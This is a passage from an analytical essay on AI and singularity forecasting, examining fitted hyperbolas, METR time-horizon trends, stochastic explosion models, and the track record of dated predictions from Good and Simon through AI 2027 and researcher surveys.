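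AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* questions whether the threshold marks any particular event. Kurzweil also predicts developments for the early 2030s, and it is unclear why those would not already transform human life. The publisher's description of Kurzweil's later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps the year 2045 but describes it as the time by which people will have connected their brains to AI and become a million times more intelligent. If the date can stay the same when the event it marks changes, the threshold does little to determine the date.

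The choice of threshold hardly changes the date on a curve this steep. According to the appendix, simulating every neuron in detail might take 10¹⁹ calculations a second instead of 10¹⁶. This thousandfold increase delays the date for matching all human brains by only six years, to 2055. The date depends far more on how the curve continues, as the table shows. All three rows start from the fitted level for 2001.

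| Growth in computing per dollar after 2001 | $1,000 matches one brain | $1,000 matches all human brains |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's fitted curve | 2023 | 2049 |
| Doubles every year | 2022 | 2055 |
| Doubles every two years | 2043 | 2110 |

Even a perfect forecast of computing power would not be enough to predict when machines will become intelligent, because the curve measures only hardware. Kurzweil also has to assume that suitable software will be ready in time.

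### Milestones that thin out with age

Kurzweil's second kind of evidence is that major changes have come closer and closer together. In the 2001 essay, he estimates that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He gets that total by applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rose continuously instead, the total would be about 14,800 years. Measuring any rate of progress, however, requires someone to decide which changes to count.

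*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) reproduces two lists of major changes in natural and human history. One, associated with Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, has 27 "canonical milestones", from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. The other, by the physicist Alexander Panov, has 20 transitions, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc. Earlier researchers measured the time between each event and the next, treated its inverse as the rate of change, and fitted hyperbolas to the results. The curve for the canonical milestones reaches infinity in 2029, and the curve for Panov's transitions does so in 2027.

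If the internet is left out, each milestone on the Modis–Kurzweil list is between a quarter and two-thirds as old as the one before, and on average a little under half as old. A person listing important events from memory or from history books would probably produce a similar pattern even if the events themselves were not accelerating. Recent centuries left more records, and their changes seem more important to the people living with the results.

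Such a list also produces a singularity at a predictable date. If each event is half as old as the one before, the gaps between events also halve, and they add up to the time between the oldest event and the present. The hyperbola therefore reaches infinity in the year from which the compiler counted the ages. A scholar in 1400 who selected past events in the same way would have found a singularity around 1400.

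Neither list defines how big an event has to be to count as a milestone. One canonical milestone combines radio, electricity, cars and aviation, and another combines a mass extinction with the first primates. One list dates the Cambrian explosion, a rapid diversification of animal life, to 430 million years ago, while the other dates it to between 590 and 510 million years ago. Their dates for the control of fire differ by about a factor of two. The lists' agreement on the general shape is weak confirmation, because both compilers were looking back from the same period.

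The acceleration may still be real. Population and output also grew faster over the long run, and counting people doesn't require choosing which ones to include. But a list of milestones is a poor basis for a date, because we can't tell from the list how much of the acceleration comes from the choice of milestones.

### How the chosen data move the date

Bellina and colleagues propose that the hyperbola arises because people and natural processes often make new things by combining existing ones, as an inventor might combine an engine with a cart. With M things there are 2^M − 1 possible combinations, so if a fixed fraction of them worked, each new thing would roughly double the rate at which others appeared. A milder version assumes that large combinations are less likely to work. In both versions, the rate of new arrivals follows a hyperbola.

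Combining earlier milestones is a plausible way to produce inventions, but it is harder to see how combining milestones such as the first flowering plants led to the domestication of fire. Because the model was fitted to the milestones, a good fit cannot show whether their spacing reflects history or the compiler's choices.

When Bellina and colleagues fitted their curves again, they got quite different dates.

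| Data | Earlier fit | New fit |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical milestones | 2029 | 2058 ± 18 years |
| Panov's transitions | 2027 | 2016 ± 3 years |
| World population | 2026 | 2084 ± 0.6 years |
| World output | 2005 | 2048 ± 0.4 years |

They attribute the differences to newer data and different fitting methods, and conclude that estimating a reliable date is almost impossible. Their date for Panov's transitions had already passed when they published it. They blame where they ended the series, which shows how strongly the result depends on the period the data cover.

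Von Foerster and colleagues used population estimates up to 1958, while the new fit covers the years 1000 to 2020. Including decades of slower growth moved the predicted date 57 years later. Yet the new date has an error margin of about seven months, which again covers only the scatter around the assumed curve. The fitted curve implies that the world was adding about 120 million people a year around 2020, but the actual figure was about 75 million.

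Bellina and colleagues also argue that real systems change in steps and so never reach a singularity. Their step-by-step calculation puts the next milestone in 2045 and the one after it in 2065, which is later than the smooth curve's date of 2058. But each gap in this calculation is about two-thirds as long as the previous one, so continuing the series would produce infinitely many milestones by about 2103. Ord's theorem gives a singularity in this case. Changing in steps prevents a singularity only if the total length of the gaps grows without limit, for instance because every gap is longer than some minimum.

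### The dispute over METR time horizons

The METR time horizon avoids the problem of choosing milestones, because METR measures it in the same way for every model. It has still produced very different dates. After METR published its result for OpenAI's GPT-5, the post *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* fitted the horizons to the curve

H = C/(t* − t)^q

where H is the horizon, C sets the scale and q determines how sharply the curve rises. The date depends on the choice of q.

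| q | Date of an infinite time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

The author considered 3 the highest reasonable exponent, partly because similar exponents in physics are usually close to 1. The author also argued that a model able to do month-long tasks should be within a few months of doing any human cognitive task, and credited this idea to Nikola Jurkovic of METR, who replied that he hadn't meant that.

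The post reported that even the simplest hyperbola, with q = 1, had a third of the error of an exponential. But a commenter found that the author had fitted the two kinds of curve differently. The author fitted the hyperbolas by minimising errors in the horizons themselves, so the longest horizons counted most. For the exponential, the author minimised errors in the logarithms of the horizons, so being wrong by a factor of two counted equally for a one-minute horizon and a two-hour one. The author then compared both on the first measure, which put the exponential at a disadvantage. When the commenter fitted both the same way, the exponential had a total error of 0.107 and the hyperbola with q = 2 had 0.141. The author accepted the correction and added it to the post.

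The original results also suggested that the horizons were close to exponential. The hyperbola's fit kept improving until q reached 40, far above the limit the author had set. As q and the time to the singularity increase together, this kind of curve becomes almost indistinguishable from an exponential over the range of the data. Each extra unit of q postpones the singularity by about half a year, so at that rate a q of 40 would put it in the mid-2040s.

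Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better test. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to part of the data and measured how well each predicted later results. It did this for four measures of capability, including the logarithm of the METR horizon. Three showed clear acceleration since 2023, but the fourth, a coding test with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none.

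A pair of straight lines best described the three measures that accelerated, with one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and one for earlier models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The METR horizon was fitted on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth, so this description has no singularity. But several curves with continuing acceleration fit individual measures nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not determine the rate of growth precisely.

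*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) found a slowdown in the METR data. It fitted an S-curve to the horizons and concluded that the steepest point had already passed. This kind of S-curve levels off at twice the height of its steepest point, so the fit implied that horizons would never reach double their level at the time. The paper does not present this as a forecast and allows that progress may not level off. Two months later, Epoch AI found that progress was accelerating, which counts against a slowdown.

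The choice of measure can also create a singularity. METR's standard horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead uses the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than people. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period, and the post suggests that it will reach human level around 2026 or 2027. In a reply under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the same author argues that this trend is probably hyperbolic, even if METR's trend is exponential.

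The horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate falls below the human rate. If the model's success rate came to decline no faster with task length than the human rate, the two would no longer cross and the horizon would be infinite. The model would then have matched people's reliability on the tasks in the test, which is an important but finite achievement.

Ord points out that an infinite horizon on METR's measure would mean perfect reliability on the kind of computer work in the benchmark, not infinite intelligence. Even at that work, another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing. The person who made the hyperbolic fit agreed that an infinite horizon would not by itself be a technological singularity.

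METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours, and METR warns against using them to estimate longer horizons. The hyperbola's dates for q = 1, 2 and 3 fall between November 2025 and November 2026, but the benchmark could not have recorded an infinite horizon on any of those dates.

### A date with a distribution

Even the correct equation might not give a precise date. Li and colleagues take the equation for fully automated AI research, using the central values of λ and β, and replace its smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times. The average wait between improvements shortens as the software gets better. They call their numbers illustrations and "not forecasts of AI development". The model leaves out shortages of computing and data, and nobody knows how big a typical improvement is.

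If each improvement doubles the quality of the software, the average waits match the doubling times in Chan and colleagues' calculation. The first is 4.5 months, each later one is 76% as long as the one before, and together they add up to 19 months. In the smooth version, every small gain immediately speeds up the rest, so the first doubling takes only 3.9 months and the curve reaches infinity earlier, after 16.65 months.

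The waits vary a great deal around their averages. Li and colleagues assume that an improvement is equally likely to arrive at any moment, however long people have already waited. The first doubling then has a 20% chance of arriving within a month and an 11% chance of taking more than ten months. Later waits are too short to make up for a very slow start. If progress instead comes in steps of 1%, the first doubling takes about 70 steps, and most of the random variation in their waits averages out.

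| Effect of each improvement | Average time to infinity | 5–95% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Practically zero |
| 10% better | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Twice as good | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Ten times as good | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

All four rows have the same initial growth rate and the same exponents. The range for doublings runs from less than ten months to more than two and a half years, even though the forecaster in this example knows everything about the process except the luck of future discoveries. In this model, whether an explosion happens still depends only on whether r is above 1, not on luck.

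As the date approaches, the forecast becomes more precise in absolute terms but not relative to the time left. After each doubling, the rest of the process is a copy of the whole process, with every average wait shortened to 76% of its previous length. The time left therefore always averages 4.2 times the current average doubling time, with a 5–95% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. When doublings take a month on average, the singularity could be anywhere from about two to seven months away. The forecast date also keeps moving later between improvements, then jumps earlier when the next one arrives.

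This makes a calendar date a poor trigger for action. Suppose governments need twelve months to prepare and want a 95% chance of being ready in time. If each improvement doubles quality, they would have to start while the average doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. The example begins at 4.5 months, so they would already be too late to have that chance.

### Noticing the acceleration in time

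Detecting an acceleration in progress early would make it easier to prepare sooner. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer would have to see to distinguish accelerating progress from steady progress with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows the initial rate and how fast an acceleration would be.

| Effect of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the verdict | Average time left |
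|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% better | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Twice as good | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 months | About 8 days |

An observer who tracks doublings can't tell that progress is accelerating until it has already sped up about tenfold. Before then, random variation in the waits between doublings hides the pattern, because a short wait could result from acceleration or luck. Tracking smaller improvements gives the observer more evidence in the same period, so they can detect the acceleration much earlier.

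Real observers would do worse because they see published papers and new models instead of every improvement, and they don't know the initial rate. Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that an unknown initial rate would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%. If the size of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of observations can rule out acceleration, since it could always be too slight to show up yet. However, the observer in the calculation sees only the timing of improvements, while someone inside an AI company could also see how much of the research AI systems were doing.

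### Why the expected wait can be infinite

Forecasters do not know the exponents either. In the smooth model, if software initially grows by 15.4% a month, the wait is 6.5 months divided by λ − β. As λ − β approaches zero, the wait grows without limit.

Suppose someone thinks that λ − β is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An explosion is then certain, and there is an even chance that it comes within 13 months. But there is also a 10% chance that it takes more than 5.4 years, a 1% chance that it takes more than 54 years, and a 0.1% chance that it takes more than 540 years. Each step is ten times less likely than the last but has waits ten times as long, so each adds about 15 months to the average, and because the steps continue without end, the average wait is infinite.

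Li and colleagues prove that the same happens for any smooth spread of beliefs that gives some weight to values right next to zero, both in the smooth model and when improvements are random. They illustrate this with a spread for r based on one of the published 90% intervals, 0.73 to 2.09. This spread gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median wait in the smooth model is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. A forecaster with these beliefs can give a median, or the chance of an explosion by a particular year, but has no finite average date.

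## The record of predicted dates

Most published dates for human-level AI or the singularity don't come from an equation. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found that surprisingly many forecasters used no model, and that some openly relied on their feelings. A date based on a feeling has no parameters to check, so the only way to test it is to wait.

A date counts as missed if it passed before 6 December 2026 without the predicted event, and a range counts as missed only once all of it has passed. A prediction is open if its date is still in the future. A few predictions cannot be judged because they give no calendar date or because the supposed forecaster denies making them. It also matters whether the forecaster was predicting human-level AI or the intelligence explosion that might follow it. Dates calculated directly from a fitted curve, such as 13 November 2026,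 test the curve more than the forecaster.

### Good, Simon and Minsky

Muehlhauser (2016), working for the funder Open Philanthropy, tracked down the original texts of many early forecasts and found that later writers often exaggerate them. Good's original forecasts, however, did give early dates, all of which have passed. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, at a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years.

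Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. People usually quote this from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings, some kinds of service work and some problem solving, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI. The prediction failed either way, since no machine in 1980 could do every kind of work. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but Deep Blue didn't beat the champion until 1997.

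In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years", and expected it to reach genius level a few months later. This may be the most quoted early forecast, but Minsky may never have made it. He denied the quotation at once and later called it "made up". Darrach's article is unreliable in other ways, describing things that the robot Shakey could not do and calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

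Excluding the remark does little to improve Minsky's record. In 1967 he wrote, under his own name, that he was convinced the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Even if a generation is as long as thirty years, that period ended in 1997 with the problem still unsolved.

### From Moravec to Legg

Few people offered dates after the early optimism faded. Only three forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser examined come from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the computer scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolate the growth of computing power until it matches an estimate of the human brain's. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) credits Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg with pioneering this method.

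In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that machines would match people by about 2028 and that supercomputers would reach the brain's computing power before 2010. Supercomputers reached his own estimate of that power earlier than he predicted, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Armstrong and Sotala complain that forecasts of this kind often skip the step of showing that AI needs no new insights.

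Solomonoff's 1985 equations date the explosion only relative to the moment when AI computers begin to add to the number of researchers. Until people agree on when that happened, nobody can call the forecast right or wrong.

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) gave the same range of dates. In 1996 Yudkowsky, then 17, predicted the singularity would occur in 2021, a date that has now passed.

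Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person in conversation, and that the singularity will come in 2045. Armstrong and Sotala cite the first prediction as already testable. This is a little generous, because the test has easy and hard versions, and a chatbot could pass a five-minute chat years before it could pass a long interrogation by experts.

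Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is unusual in having stated a full probability distribution and kept to it. At the end of 2011 he left his estimate for human-level AI unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and a mean of 2028. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than half, provisionally 65%. By minimal AGI he means a system that can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can.

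Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, uses a stricter definition that requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities. *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer".

Anthropic's predicted date for AGI, early 2027, is earlier than either. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says it is unclear how much probability the company gives this prediction. Some of Anthropic's statements suggest more than 50%, while others are weaker. The post predicts that the claim will be clearly falsified by the middle of 2027.

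### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, gives a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. That November they added that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

The gap between the two arose partly because Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved later while the scenario was being written. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when they began. By publication Kokotajlo's median was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which places the scenario at about the 80th percentile for speed.

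The forecasts have changed repeatedly, and the predicted event has changed along with the date. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is defined the same way, with researchers in place of programmers and research in place of coding.

| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
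|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

During 2025 the dates moved later. Lifland's median for an AI at least as good as top experts at nearly every cognitive task went from 2031 in April to 2035 in November. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows dates for an AI that can match the best engineers at coding also moving later, then moving sharply earlier in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the move to earlier dates mainly to METR's time horizons, which Kokotajlo now thought were doubling every four months rather than every 5.5. In August AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again. It also clarified that its dates assume AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so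 a delay caused by a deliberate slowdown would not count as a miss.

The latest revision was the largest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their main reason was METR's new estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group infers that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November.

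Extrapolating the new data gives dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. METR's estimate for one company affects the forecast most, so correcting that estimate could move the forecast again.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this figure to about 75%. The August estimate from the AI Futures Project was 70–90%. The scenario's largest numerical error was in its forecast of public attention to AI. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and there is no sign that it has. On the narrower question of how much AI is speeding up AI research, however, the November estimate puts actual progress five months ahead of the scenario.

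### The dates side by side

| Forecaster | Event | Predicted date | Stated confidence | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Explosive growth of science | 1978 | A guess | Explosion | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | More probable than not | Explosion | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | "c. 1994 ± 10" | Explosion | Missed |
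| Simon, 1960 (in a 1965 book) | Machines capable of any human work | 1980 | Flat statement | Human level | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation | "Convinced" | Human level | Missed |
| Minsky, 1970, as quoted by Darrach | Intelligence of an average human | 1973–1978 | Minsky denied it | Human level | Impossible to judge |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Infinite research community | 4.5–21.5 years after a starting point | Depends on spending | Explosion | Impossible to judge |
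| Moravec, 1988 | Machines equal to people | About 2028 | Single date | Human level | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Surprised if outside the range | Explosion | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity | 2021 | Single date | Explosion | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computer passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Single date | Human level | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Single date | Explosion | Open |
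| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI | Most likely 2025, mean 2028 | Full distribution | Human level | Open |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Superintelligence through automated research | 2027 | Most likely year | Explosion | Open |
| Anthropic | AGI | Early 2027 | Unclear | Human level | Open |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028–2029 | Expects it | Human level | Open |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Likely | Explosion | Open |
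| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | About 65% | Human level | Open |

Good, Vinge and Lifland's group predicted when a system that would set off the explosion would arrive, which is why their forecasts have that label. A superhuman researcher could arrive by the predicted date without the explosion following.

### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala studied a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year. He used the midpoint when forecasters gave a range, and the year by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance when they gave probabilities.

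The predictions commonly differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI was 16 to 25 years away, a range that included 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed clustered in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and many people have since repeated this.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The paper had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala agreed that this had probably happened, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by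 the forecaster's field.

| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers aiming at general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although each is small. Every group except the outsiders prefers 10 to 25 years. These differences don't show which group is more accurate, because none of the later dates has arrived.

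There is little support for the popular theory that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives, in time to save them. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* found practically no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI.

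AI Impacts also cleaned the data. It removed duplicates, survey averages and other doubtful entries and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. Forecasts from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future, but the six made before 1980 all expected it in less than the overall median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been typical, that would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, so they do seem to have been more optimistic than later ones.

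The sample is narrower than its size suggests. Muehlhauser attributes 46 of the 65 predictions to three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who collected the data worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose co-founder Yudkowsky belonged to the futurist circle. Collectors from another part of the field might have found different forecasts.

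### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil made enough short-range predictions for people to calculate a success rate, though the rate depends a good deal on who calculates it. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and counted 127 of them, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct.

Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book, and their grades were split about evenly between right and wrong. In 2020, volunteers graded the same book's predictions for 2019 and judged more than half clearly false. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), includes Kurzweil's record as one of its five case studies.

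Getting half of such specific predictions right after ten years is respectable, but the predictions for the second decade were much less accurate. Many of the predictions also concern consumer devices such as portable computers and displays, so a good score on them would be little evidence that the predictions for 2029 or 2045 are right.

### What surveys of researchers expected

Surveys reach people who would never publish a predicted date. The wording and the respondents differ between surveys, so the medians are only roughly comparable.

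| Year | Respondents | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Between 1992 and 2022 |
| 2005 | 26 technologists | 2085 |
| 2012–2013 | AI experts | 2040–2050 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 |

Respondents to the 1972 survey were more cautious than the famous quotations from early AI suggest. Muehlhauser reports that only 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, while 42% thought they would take more than 50. The median predicted date has still passed. He knows of no other survey until 2005, when the typical answer was 2085, according to AI Impacts. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found a median of 2040 to 2050 for an even chance of human-level systems and 2075 for a 90% chance.

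The 13-year jump between 2022 and 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT. If the earlier estimates were firm, one more year of ordinary evidence should have moved them much less. The answers also depend heavily on the question. In 2023 the researchers gave an even chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked about machines being able to fully automate every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2116. It's hard to see why machines that are better at every task would need another 69 years to be able to do every job.

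*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Another is that optimists about the field may be more likely to become AI researchers. The headline year also depends on the analyst's judgement. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that respondents give a few pairs of years and probabilities, and the analyst must choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

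### Milestones that came early

Some predictions have also erred by setting dates too late. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs of the time, guessed that a computer might need ten more years to beat a top professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on other questions, gave 2.3%. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) records that a Google DeepMind system scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for gold.

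The largest miss was in research mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In a 2025 panel, a quarter of experts had put the chance by 2040 at 30%. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

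Todd scored a range of other forecasts for the end of 2026.

| Forecast | Expected by the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, score on the FrontierMath test | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, score on the LiveCodeBench Pro coding test | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters, METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
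| Superforecasters, combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd predicted faster progress than most people on both tests, but still underestimated it. Even *AI 2027*, a deliberately fast scenario, had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as developments they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

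This evidence covers about eighteen months, a period chosen after progress had sped up. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a shorter period and discusses forecasts that overshot. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The events that came earlier than forecast are test scores, mathematical results and sales. Researchers can date these exactly, but none of them amounts to human-level AI or an intelligence explosion.

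### Why the misses are easier to find

Until human-level AI arrives, any predicted date for it has either passed or is still in the future, so no prediction can have come true yet. The dates that have passed are also the early ones, since a forecast of 2085 can't have failed yet. The record so far would therefore be a string of failures whether human-level AI is two years away or two hundred.

Bold forecasts are also more likely to reach print. Most early papers on AI gave no date, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics had less reason to write one down. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider estimated that people and machines would work in partnership for 15 years before machines could do the thinking alone, but he added that the 15 years "may be 10 or 500", and few people quote this estimate. AI Impacts tried to measure this bias towards bold forecasts by comparing public statements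 with surveys of similar people. The surveys gave later dates in about half of the comparisons, and the overall difference was around a decade.

Some modern lists add to the distortion by how they choose entries. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) has a failure rate of 100% across 29 predictions because it includes only failures. It lists Legg's estimate, though it notes that the estimate was the peak of a distribution. AI Forecast Ledger logs what it calls the "loudest" predictions, and one of the five it has settled came true. The four misses include a forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by May 2026, so at least at that company, the forecast was early by months.

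*Vernor Vinge*, from Boys Who Cried AI, says Vinge's prediction failed in 2023, thirty years after his essay opened by promising the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". But the same essay gives an explicit range that runs to 2030. Newspapers also oversimplify living forecasters' predictions. After the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its new model, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that this and similar articles contained substantial errors about its members' views.

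The eighteen predictions in the table above are also a selection of famous ones, so their failure rate does not apply to forecasters in general. Good made half of the predictions that had missed by 6 December 2026. The status of all eighteen on that date is as follows.

| Status | Human-level AI | Explosion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Open | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Impossible to judge | 1 | 1 | 2 |

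## How much missed dates count against the argument

A missed date counts against the prediction of that date. It counts against a forecasting method only if the method produced the date, and against the mechanism of an intelligence explosion only if the date depended on that mechanism.

Good's argument about machines that design better machines contains no dates. His prediction that such a machine would exist by 1978 was wrong, but that did not weaken the argument. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated the date 13 November 2026 from an equation in which population growth speeds up as the population gets larger, so if the date is wrong, the equation is wrong too.

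| Missed date | Where it came from | What the miss counts against |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 (Good) | A guess | The guess |
| 1980 (Simon) | A judgement about the pace of AI research | Simon's judgement |
| 23 July 2005 (infinite world output) | A fitted hyperbola | The hyperbola |
| 6 November 2025 (infinite METR time horizon) | A fitted hyperbola | The hyperbola, but only weakly, since METR's tasks could not have recorded an infinite horizon |
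| 13 November 2026 (infinite population) | A feedback mechanism and a fitted equation | Both |

### Why critics hold the record against the hypothesis

Critics can argue that people who keep getting dates wrong no longer deserve to be believed. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all had poor records. Patrick Dixon scored highest, at 10%, while Kurzweil scored 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

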